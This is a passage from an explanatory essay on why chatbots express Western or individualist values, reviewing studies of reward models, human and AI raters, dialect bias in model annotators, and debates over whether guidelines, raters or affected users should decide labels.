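These figures compare survey answers with chatbot advice only roughly. For arranged marriage, for example, the survey answers are about divorce, and a 3 on the survey scale needn't mean the same as a 3 for advice. The method also partly determines the order of the countries, since a chatbot that gave everyone identical advice would show the largest gap wherever survey answers were most collectivist. The three chatbots did adapt somewhat, giving users elsewhere more collectivist advice than their standard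 answer in English, but on average this advice was still more individualist than local opinion.

A model built for a particular country doesn't necessarily express that country's opinions. *Fluent but Foreign*, a 2025 study, compared models' answers to 94 survey questions with those of Indians and Americans, and found nearly all the models closer to the Americans. Sarvam-M, a model for Indian languages built on one from the European company Mistral, leaned further towards the American answers than the Mistral model did.

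American assumptions also appear in answers that involve no opinion. *Location Not Found* (2026) tested 32 models and found that American answers made up 50 percent of their output, compared with 26 percent of the answers in the data. But some models' opinions may be closer to a blend of several countries' views than to those of any one country. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) found that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 agreed about equally with its six top-ranked countries, and describes its opinions as a cross-country average.

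Kenya and the Philippines are missing from most of these comparisons. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) includes Kenya, but it tests whether telling a model to answer for a country moves it towards that country's opinions. This measures how well the model can imitate Kenyans when told to, but any influence from Kenyan raters should show up even without that instruction.

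Reward models also match some groups' opinions better than others. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven open reward models with the answers that different groups of Americans gave to 493 survey questions. The models differed a lot in how well they matched people overall, but the order of the groups, from best to worst match, tended to be similar across models. The best match was with people from the American South who had less formal education, which does not fit the usual complaint that chatbots have the values of Californian engineers.

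### Which ingredient causes the lean

A chatbot can lean Western even if its raters' opinions did shape it. If most people who rate general English answers live in rich English-speaking countries, as they did for HelpSteer3, their influence would produce that lean. An American guideline would also produce it, and so would training text written mainly by Westerners. Polling a finished chatbot can't separate these causes, so researchers have to change one and keep the others the same.

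*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examines the influence of the model that a developer starts from. The researchers asked reward models, "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and had them score every entry in their vocabularies as an answer. Reward models built on Google's Gemma tended to score words such as "love" highest, while those built on Meta's Llama gave relatively higher scores to words such as "freedom". The researchers then used identical ratings to train their own reward models from both starting points. The difference shrank during the first third of training and then stopped shrinking.

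Training on about 100,000 comparisons or more largely closed the gap between the Llama and Gemma versions, but not the gap between either of them and a version built on the Chinese model Qwen. HelpSteer3 has fewer than half that many comparisons. The experiment used small models and measured broad themes, not national opinion, so the threshold may be different for other values. Still, it shows that the same choices by the same raters can produce reward models with different values.

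The example answers a model learns from also affect the opinions it expresses. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained Llama and Qwen models on two collections of examples, then asked them 550 questions about 11 subjects, including immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed. Neither collection was meant to teach a view on immigration, but each changed a Llama model's answers about it. When the model was trained on WildChat, a set of real conversations with the older ChatGPT model GPT-3.5, its probability of a neutral answer rose by 38 points, mostly in the first tenth of training. When the same starting model was trained on Alpaca, a set of machine-written examples, its probability of a supportive answer rose by 15 points instead.

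Preference training then changed these positions much less, including when it used comparisons that people had made for Anthropic. On most subjects, the answers stayed roughly as they were after training on the examples. Bhatia and colleagues call the changes minimal to none, which is slightly too strong, because two of their three training methods raised support on climate change by 20 and 27 points when they used a second dataset, rated by a model.

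The preferred and rejected answers in these datasets usually took the same side and differed in length, tone or style. To test whether this was the reason, Bhatia and colleagues had a model write 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. Direct preference optimization, which uses no separate reward model, now raised support for immigration by 53 points when the supportive answer was always preferred. When the opposing answer was always preferred, it moved the model only part of the way toward opposing immigration. Training with a separate reward model had almost no effect unless the researchers weakened the penalty for changing the chatbot.

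This may explain much of what happens to raters' opinions. If a Kenyan rater has to choose between two answers that take the same side on immigration, her choice can't express a view on it. She can still reward the more polite or formal answer, so her ratings may affect the chatbot's manner but not its opinions.

Deliberately collecting data that reflects different values can change the results. *PLURAL* (2026) describes a dataset built for this purpose. In a blind test, Indian evaluators had a 72 percent chance of preferring the model trained on it to the original, and Japanese evaluators a 71 percent chance. Brazilians showed no clear preference. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) reports that reward models adapted to Chile, Australia, Mexico and Canada came closer to those countries' survey answers. However, the test excluded New Zealand and Israel because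 the method had already done worse than the alternatives there, so the four successes are a favourable selection.

The effects of the guideline and the raters are the hardest to separate, because requesters normally give all raters the same guideline. An experiment could have Kenyans and Americans compare the same pairs of answers, chosen to differ in values. Half of each group would follow an American guideline, and the other half would give their own views. Researchers would then train four copies of one model, one on each set of ratings. The two copies trained under the guideline should express similar opinions if the guideline determines the models' opinions, while the two Kenyan copies should resemble each other if the raters do. Comparing models from different companies can't separate these effects, because the companies also differ in their original training text, examples and prompts.

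### When a model does the rating

AI feedback removes most of the human raters from this process. The developer first writes down principles, for example that an answer should be honest and shouldn't demean anyone. The chatbot writes two answers to a prompt. A rater model then receives the prompt, both answers and one or more of the principles, and picks the answer that better fits those principles. Its choice goes into the dataset in place of a person's. Training then continues as before, with a reward model or directly on the comparisons.

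People still write the principles, and may also write detailed scoring criteria for particular tasks or check a sample of the model's decisions. That sample can be very small. Bhatia and colleagues had GPT-4o classify thousands of answers, and two of them checked 100 of its decisions and agreed with 92 percent. A worker who used to compare answers all day could now affect the result only when she disagrees with the model on a small sample.

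A set of principles works much like a prescriptive guideline and has the same gaps. A developer can tell the model to respect cultural differences, but how it applies that instruction to a user in Nairobi depends on what it has already learned about what such a user would find disrespectful. The principles can also favour one side of a cultural difference. Jeripity Venkata suggests that Claude's individualist advice partly reflects Anthropic's written principles, which emphasise personal autonomy. Those principles can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.4, from a different company, was just as individualist.

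Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, point out that AI feedback passes on the preferences of the model doing the rating. Their own results illustrate this. They tested how well models of up to 14 billion parameters could predict which of two answers had been preferred in three existing datasets. The largest model was right 89.9 percent of the time on Nectar and 71.2 percent on UltraFeedback, both of which contain GPT-4's ratings. On Anthropic's human comparisons it was right 47.2 percent of the time, slightly worse than chance. Anthropic's raters often disagreed with each other, but a better score was still possible. These are small models, and a stronger one would probably do better.

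Galatolo and Beloucif also looked at activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads. Before post-training, preferred and rejected answers from PRISM, the international collection of chatbot ratings, produced noticeably different activations. After post-training, the difference was much smaller or gone, whereas with standard preference datasets it grew. The researchers take this as a sign that post-trained models judge poorly for people outside the mainstream. That is plausible, although a weaker internal difference doesn't prove that a model will choose badly.

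### What model raters get wrong

Every model in a large test showed bias against African American English. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, gave 19 models from nine American, European and Chinese organisations 15 short self-introductions, each in standard American English and in African American English. The content was identical, but the second version used features such as "ain't" and left out some forms of "to be". The models rated the tone as professional 77 percentage points less often for the African American version, with gaps ranging from about 15 points to 99. All 19 were also less likely to rate the writer as educated or worth hiring.

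Names had much smaller effects than dialect. In hiring, all 19 models actually rated people with Arab or black-sounding names as slightly more hireable than people with white-sounding names. Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected, and perhaps overcorrected, the bias that auditors most often look for but left the dialect bias in place. A developer who checked only names could easily conclude that its model was a fair rater.

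The experiment has no human ratings of the same texts, so it can't show whether models are harsher than people. Many human raters, in Kenya as well as America, would probably also call standard English more professional. Törnberg tested only American cues and doesn't claim that models would rate Nigerian or Philippine English as low. But raters on a human team disagree with each other, while a developer who uses one model for all its ratings applies that model's bias to every comparison. Switching to another company's model wouldn't have removed the bias Törnberg found.

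Model raters also vary less between countries than people do. For *CuBEs* (2026), Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji had 60 people in 12 countries judge short conversations for problems such as stereotyping and encouraging delusions. One conversation concerned *usog*, a Filipino folk explanation for illness. The AI named medical causes first but agreed to help keep a record for the doctor, and participants judged whether this validated the belief. A model had written both the conversations and the reasons attached to each possible answer, so participants only had to choose an answer.

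Filipinos, Nigerians and Pakistanis were the strictest about stereotypes. All 12 countries agreed on only one of 11 questions. Gemini 3 Flash, which the researchers chose as their automated judge, matched the majority in each country 67.7 percent of the time. Like the other models, it tended towards one typical verdict and didn't adjust enough for the country. These majorities are fragile because each country had only five people. The conversations were also adapted to each country, so some of the differences may come from the texts. Ayad and colleagues found that models agreed best with people in countries where people agreed with each other, such as Nigeria, which suggests that some of the models' apparent errors reflected disagreement among people in the same country.

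A study from Nepal is more encouraging about model raters, but only when the models are given the right instructions. For *NepPlural*, Nyachhyon, Khatiwada and Timilsina (2026) collected YouTube comments about young people leaving the country, written in Nepali, English or a mixture. Three native speakers and three models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6) labelled 300 of them for the writer's stance on migration, motive, values and emotion.

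When the models had to label every comment, one at a time, they agreed with each other more than the Nepalis agreed among themselves (0.72 against 0.55, where 1 is perfect). But the Nepalis had judged that 39 percent of the comments expressed no position on migration. The models gave those comments a stance and a motive anyway, and they often chose the same ones. On a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, the models scored only about 0.5 against the Nepalis' labels.

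Nyachhyon and colleagues then let the models label a comment as expressing no position. On comments where two Nepalis agreed, the models now scored 0.75 to 0.86, while the third Nepali averaged 0.75. These were the easier cases, since the test left out comments on which the two disagreed. The models still made mistakes, and all three models classified a question about how much one can save abroad as support for migration. In a separate test, the researchers asked models to write as people with either individualist or family- and nation-minded views. They found no sign that the models played the individualist roles better, although the sample was too small to detect a gap of less than about 20 points.

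The three models agreed so well that their first set of labels would have passed the kind of quality check vendors use on human raters. The error was found only because three Nepalis had read the same 300 comments.

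## Whether raters' own judgement should count

The researchers in Nepal treated the judgement of three local readers as the standard and faulted the models for departing from it. A requester with its own guideline might have decided that the readers were wrong instead. Experiments can show how far raters and a guideline differ, but not which should be followed. Some people would favour the guideline, some the rater's judgement, and others the judgement of the people who use the chatbot or are affected by it.

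### The case for the guideline

Somebody has to answer for what a chatbot does, and a company that writes a rule can't easily blame its raters for the result. Anyone can criticise a public rule and demand a change, which is hardly possible with the private opinions of several thousand raters. Raters also have no mandate from users. Vendors hired them because they were available, knew English and accepted the pay. Users had no say in whether Nigerian judgement should count when Remotasks opened in Nigeria, or stop counting when it left.

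Requesters mostly take this position in practice. Google, for example, tells its search raters not to rely on their own opinions.

*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) offers a way to check whether raters keep to agreed principles. Suppose the principles are helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. If all three favour answer A and the rater picks B, the paper calls her choice arbitrary. If helpfulness favours A and harmlessness favours B, she has to use her discretion, and the paper measures how often she sides with each. A rater who chooses the harmless answer in 70 of 100 such conflicts gives harmlessness a priority of 0.7 over helpfulness. A requester could publish these figures alongside its rules, so that outsiders could see how raters applied them. But a choice that is arbitrary by this definition needn't be wrong, since the rater may have noticed something that none of the principles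 cover.

Conflicts between principles also weaken the argument for leaving everything to the guideline. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) compares the rater's job to interpreting a law. "Avoid harm" and "respect free speech" don't settle which matters more in a borderline case, so the rater has to decide. The paper cites evidence that priorities differ between datasets and between raters.

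The argument from accountability also works only if people can read the guideline, because users can't object to a rule they have never seen. NVIDIA published its rules for HelpSteer3, but Surge AI's safety document and Scale AI's project files became public by accident.

### The case for the rater

In *Moving toward truly responsible AI development in the global AI market*, Okolo and Tano (2024) argue that Western clients undervalue what workers know and force them to use Western categories. Moderators recognise local slang and symbols that automated systems miss, and people who label tone know how their own culture expresses sarcasm. Okolo and Tano want companies to treat these workers as collaborators who help write and refine the guidelines.

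In *Why AI Is WEIRD and Shouldn't Be This Way*, Mihalcea, Ignat and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that most labelling standards ignore how much people around the world differ. They imagine a Romanian boy who asks an AI system for male role models and gets Nicolae Ceaușescu, the former dictator. A Romanian rater would probably reject that answer at once, even if no guideline covered it.

Another argument is based on labour rights. AI Now Institute's *Why AI Needs Ethics from Below*, an essay about Venezuelan platform workers, argues that scholars can't say what ethical AI is without respecting the rights and potential of the people whose work makes it possible. This is a good reason to pay raters properly and listen to them, but a weaker reason to give them the final say over answers that other people will read.

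Okolo and Tano's argument is strongest when the rater knows a fact, for example that a word is a slur in Nairobi, and weaker when she just likes formal prose. Her knowledge is also mostly about her own country, and the user may live in another.

### The case for the people affected

The third position gives no special weight to either the requester's judgement or the rater's. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) come close to it in *Jury Learning*, arguing that developers must decide openly whose views a system reflects and that the choice should depend on who has a stake. Gay and transgender people may know more about transphobic comments than the general public does, so a developer might give their labels on such comments more weight.

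Their example is an imaginary news-sharing site whose founder, Saanvi, finds that her community often disagrees with a standard toxicity filter. She lets members try out different panels of raters and agree on one. The members reserve four of its twelve seats for the group an article is about, such as women for articles about women's rights.

The difficulty is deciding who is affected. A chatbot's answer can affect the user, the person the user is writing to and people who will never see it, and these groups may want different things. They are also much harder to consult than raters, who are already paid for their work.

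### One rater and two users

In the earlier example, a man wants help with a marriage proposal. Answer A describes a pleasant evening, while answer B first suggests that he speak to both families. A rater in Nairobi prefers B, but the American guideline forbids lecturing.

If the man is American, the three positions mostly agree. The guideline favours A. Someone who values local knowledge has little reason to overrule the guideline, because the rater knows a different country, and insisting on B would impose her norms on him. American users would probably prefer A too, though some come from families who expect to be asked.

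If he is Kenyan, the same guideline still favours A. The rater has a much better claim here than in the first case, because whoever wrote the rule may never have thought about Kenyan users. A defender of the rule could say that consistency matters and that he can ask about the families himself. The rater is also only one fluent, online Kenyan, and the experiment in 21 countries found far more variation between individuals than between countries. The third position would have the company ask a range of Kenyan users and also consider the woman he wants to marry, who may not want her family to hear about it first.

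There is also a practical problem. If the two men type the same words, the reward model scores each answer the same for both. Suppose nine tenths of the ratings reflect what American users want, and 80 percent of those favour A. The other tenth reflect what Kenyan users want, and 30 percent of those favour A. The pooled preference for A is 75 percent (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3), so training pushes the chatbot towards A for both men. Kenyan judgement can help Kenyan users only if the developer also gives the model the user's location.

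A harder case is a gay man in Nairobi who wants dating advice from a chatbot, when the rater disapproves of his relationships. An American guideline would probably require the chatbot to help him, and he has his own claim to that help. But the rater may know which meeting places are risky, and the person who wrote the guideline probably doesn't. A requester could therefore use the rater's knowledge of the danger without accepting her view that the man deserves no help.

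### Keeping every label and choosing a jury

The simplest proposal is to keep minority answers by storing each rater's label, with some information about the rater, instead of one verdict per item. Gordon and colleagues used a collection of 107,620 social media comments, each scored for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people. The 17,280 raters also reported their race, gender, politics, age and education. Two raters disagreed 35.9 percent of the time about whether a comment was toxic at all.

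The researchers trained a model to predict each rater's score from the comment's text, the groups the rater belongs to and how the rater differs from those groups. For black raters, its predictions were wrong by 0.65 points on average, compared with 1.12 for a standard model trained on pooled labels. For Asian raters, the errors were 0.62 and 0.83. The standard model was therefore much less accurate for black raters than for Asian raters, and keeping the individual labels removed most of that gap.

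The new model also predicted the average score of ten raters more accurately, with an error of 0.27 against 0.41. But the comparison favoured the new model because it was given the identities of the ten raters.

Storing labels that a requester has already bought costs almost nothing, but collecting five for every item is expensive. The toxicity collection contains about 538,000 labels, and the same number of chatbot ratings would cost over half a million dollars at Lambert's price of a dollar or more per human comparison. Raters must also tell the requester their race and politics, and people who depend on the work can't easily refuse. A filter must still either remove a comment or leave it, so somebody has to decide whose labels count.

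In jury learning, a method Gordon and colleagues propose, the developer explicitly decides whose judgement counts by specifying a jury, for example six women and six men with a certain mix of races. The system fills the seats at random with suitable raters from the dataset, predicts how each would score a new comment and averages the predictions. It repeats this with many juries and takes the median result. Choosing individual raters, rather than assigning one opinion to a whole group, reduces the risk of stereotyping.

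To test the idea, the researchers asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries for an imaginary platform, and analysed the 16 usable designs. The moderators gave non-white people a share of seats 2.9 times their share of the original raters, 74 percent of whom were white. Most said they wanted diversity or equal representation, and ten gave priority to groups that the sample comments attacked. The new juries reversed 13.6 percent of the standard model's decisions, which *The Consensus Trap* cites as 14 percent. Raters had disagreed 46.4 percent of the time about the comments whose decisions were reversed, against 37.2 percent for the others.

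So the choice of jury matters, mainly for divisive comments, but a reversed decision isn't necessarily better. The model predicts how jurors would rate a new comment without asking them, and its predictions for the raters on these juries were still off by an average of 0.62 points, on a scale where one point separates "non-toxic" from "slightly toxic". Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could use the method to exclude a group on purpose, or include racists on a jury by mistake. The developer chooses the jury unless, like Saanvi, it gives that choice to others.

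The method also can't include jurors who aren't represented in the data. The researchers had to drop about 4 percent of the requested juror profiles because too few raters matched them. A developer who wanted Kenyan jurors for English answers would find none in HelpSteer3. The experiment used American racial categories and toxicity scores, so it is only indirect evidence about chatbot answers in Kenya.

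### A guideline for each country

Okolo and Tano recommend adapting guidelines to the norms of the regions where the workers live. The rater in Nairobi would then follow a Kenyan guideline even when she judges an answer for an American. Google's search guidelines instead use the user's locale, which suits both versions of the marriage example better. Okolo and Tano report no trial of adapted guidelines, so we can only guess how such guidelines would affect a chatbot.

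Each country's version of the guideline needs local authors, its own gold questions and enough local raters to check it. Small samples are a serious danger; *CuBEs* used only five people to represent each country. A company that based Kenya's guideline on five interviews might just replace an American's idea of good manners with the ideas of five people in Nairobi.

Even a large sample can produce a caricature if the company reduces it to a rule such as "Kenyans prefer formality". Mihalcea and colleagues point out that people often belong to more than one culture. A majority's norm can also harm a minority, as it might harm the gay man in Nairobi. A Singaporean guideline based on the votes in CREHate would have allowed the complaint about Malays. A company could set some protections that no local version may remove, but it would then have to decide which ones, and many of its critics would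 call them Western.

### Letting raters help write the categories

In *Reimagining Data Work*, Gao, Cruxên and colleagues (2026) tried letting the people who label data also shape the categories. Between December 2024 and October 2025, 79 people from 35 countries helped label news reports about feminicide, the killing of women because of their gender. They looked for harmful practices, such as blaming the victim, and for good ones, such as explaining the wider problem. Most were activists, journalists or researchers, so the trial can't show how hired raters would respond.

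Fifty people attended the first workshop, which used English, Spanish and Portuguese. Gao and colleagues had drafted one set of categories in English and translated it. Their example of sensational language, "passionate outburst", became *crimen pasional* in Spanish, a phrase that people have long used to excuse such murders. Participants also disagreed about whether a report should give the exact location of a crime, partly because countries document crimes differently. The researchers gave up on a single set of categories and held separate workshops in Spanish and English.

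In the Spanish workshop, 31 participants, mostly from Latin America, discussed articles in groups from the same country or region. One group explained that mentioning "machete blows" can stigmatise people in the Caribbean, and refined the category for language that portrays people as outsiders. The group reached what Gao and colleagues call a "tactical consensus", a negotiated agreement good enough for a particular place and purpose.

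The English workshop had only 14 participants, from countries as far apart as Nepal and Kenya, and most spoke English as a second language. They had useful discussions about terms such as "honour killing" and "dowry death", but found it much harder to agree on shared categories. Gao and colleagues concluded that English had brought together "too much" diversity. This is discouraging for English-language chatbots, whose users are at least as varied.

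The participants improved the work by adding a category for passive sentences that hide the killer's responsibility and by finding six problems in one article that the researchers' own labels had missed. Mihalcea and colleagues give two other examples of this approach, MaRVL and CVQA, collections for which native speakers helped choose the concepts, questions and images.

Participation takes time and money. Gao and colleagues paid $60 for the second round of workshops, or $100 to people who led a group. Only 28 people later labelled articles independently, averaging 15.5 each. They received $40, plus $50 to $150 if they did more. Even at the minimum rates, that comes to nearly $9 per labelled article, not counting the researchers' time. The participants also shared feminist commitments, which made agreement easier. A company that brought together raters who disagreed about feminism might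 get no consensus, or might hold the workshops for show and keep its old rules.

### The right to flag or refuse

The Communications Workers of America, a union, has evidence about what happens when raters want to turn down a task. For its report *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the union and the campaign group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15. When asked which benefits they wanted, 35 percent chose the ability to opt out of sensitive content. Most said they could already opt out or move to another project, but 11 percent said they would lose their job if they didn't sign a consent form. One worker feared that opting out would leave them with no tasks.

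These workers mainly wanted to avoid distressing material, which is different from refusing to apply a rule they consider wrong. Google's raters once had something closer to a right to pass. According to CWA, Google encouraged them to pass specialised answers to someone with more expertise, but in late 2024 it began asking them to rate the parts they understood. Rating only part of an answer is faster and doesn't require the requester to find another rater, but a mistake in the rest may go unnoticed.

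Refusal can also distort the data. Suppose ten people rate a joke, and four find it unacceptable. If two of those four refuse the task, the requester receives two objections out of eight ratings, or 25 percent instead of 40. Letting raters flag the task with a written reason avoids this if someone reads the reason and the rater still gets paid. CWA's survey shows that workers want to be able to refuse some tasks, but it doesn't measure how refusals affect a dataset.

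### What raters' organisations ask for

The organisations that represent raters and moderators mostly ask for better working conditions rather than a say over guidelines. SUPERRR Lab's *Data workers demand safe and fair conditions* lists eight demands that Kenyan and German workers, including members of the Data Labelers Association, drew up in Nairobi. The workers want equal standards worldwide, direct contracts with the tech companies, clear job descriptions, paid holidays, mental health care, recognition as a profession, freedom to organise and an end to confidentiality agreements. None of the demands is for influence over what counts as a correct label.

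The same is true of UNI Global Union's *Global content moderators alliance demands Mental Health Protocols in Tech supply chain* (2025). The union federation notes that tech companies control the review policies moderators apply, but its eight protocols cover matters such as trauma training, quotas and wages. The committees it wants workers to elect would oversee health and safety.

The Data Labelers Association is drafting its code of conduct with Kenya's labour and IT ministries, among others. WageIndicator's *Data Labelers Association speaks up for invisible workers* mentions sick leave and maternity leave, and AFP (2025) adds freedom of association. Dachwitz (2026), in *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte*, reports on a newer network, Data Workers United, which held its first meeting in late November 2026. More than a hundred people attended online, and workers asked for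 visibility and recognition. The network plans to offer training and help with labour disputes.

The association's president, Joan Kinyua, comes closest to asking for a say over the work itself. In *Human Capital*, Kinyua (2026) wants to know who the client is and what the technology is for, and to discuss it with them, because "I might have better feedback". Kinyua describes a colleague at Tech for Animals who learns what the AI is for and takes part in decisions. CWA similarly wants companies to treat data workers as experts who can improve the systems. But CWA's interviewees complained more about unclear instructions than about foreign values. One fact-checker described three or four revisions in quick succession, and a worker in Texas had to reach 97 percent accuracy with documents that didn't cover many of the answers.

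These priorities don't prove that raters are content with the guidelines. Someone who may lose a week's pay without explanation has more urgent problems than the definition of hate speech, and many of the people making these demands moderate social media rather than rate chatbots. Some of the demands would also make it easier to challenge a rule. Raters can't criticise a guideline in public while a confidentiality agreement forbids them to mention it, and a union that can bargain over pay could later bargain over instructions. The German development agency GIZ (2026) recommends ways for workers to raise concerns collectively, which could cover either working conditions or the guidelines.

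Better pay terms could also free raters to use their own judgement. AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya's Content Moderators* cites testimony that moderators could lose money for missing their targets even when the content was unclear.
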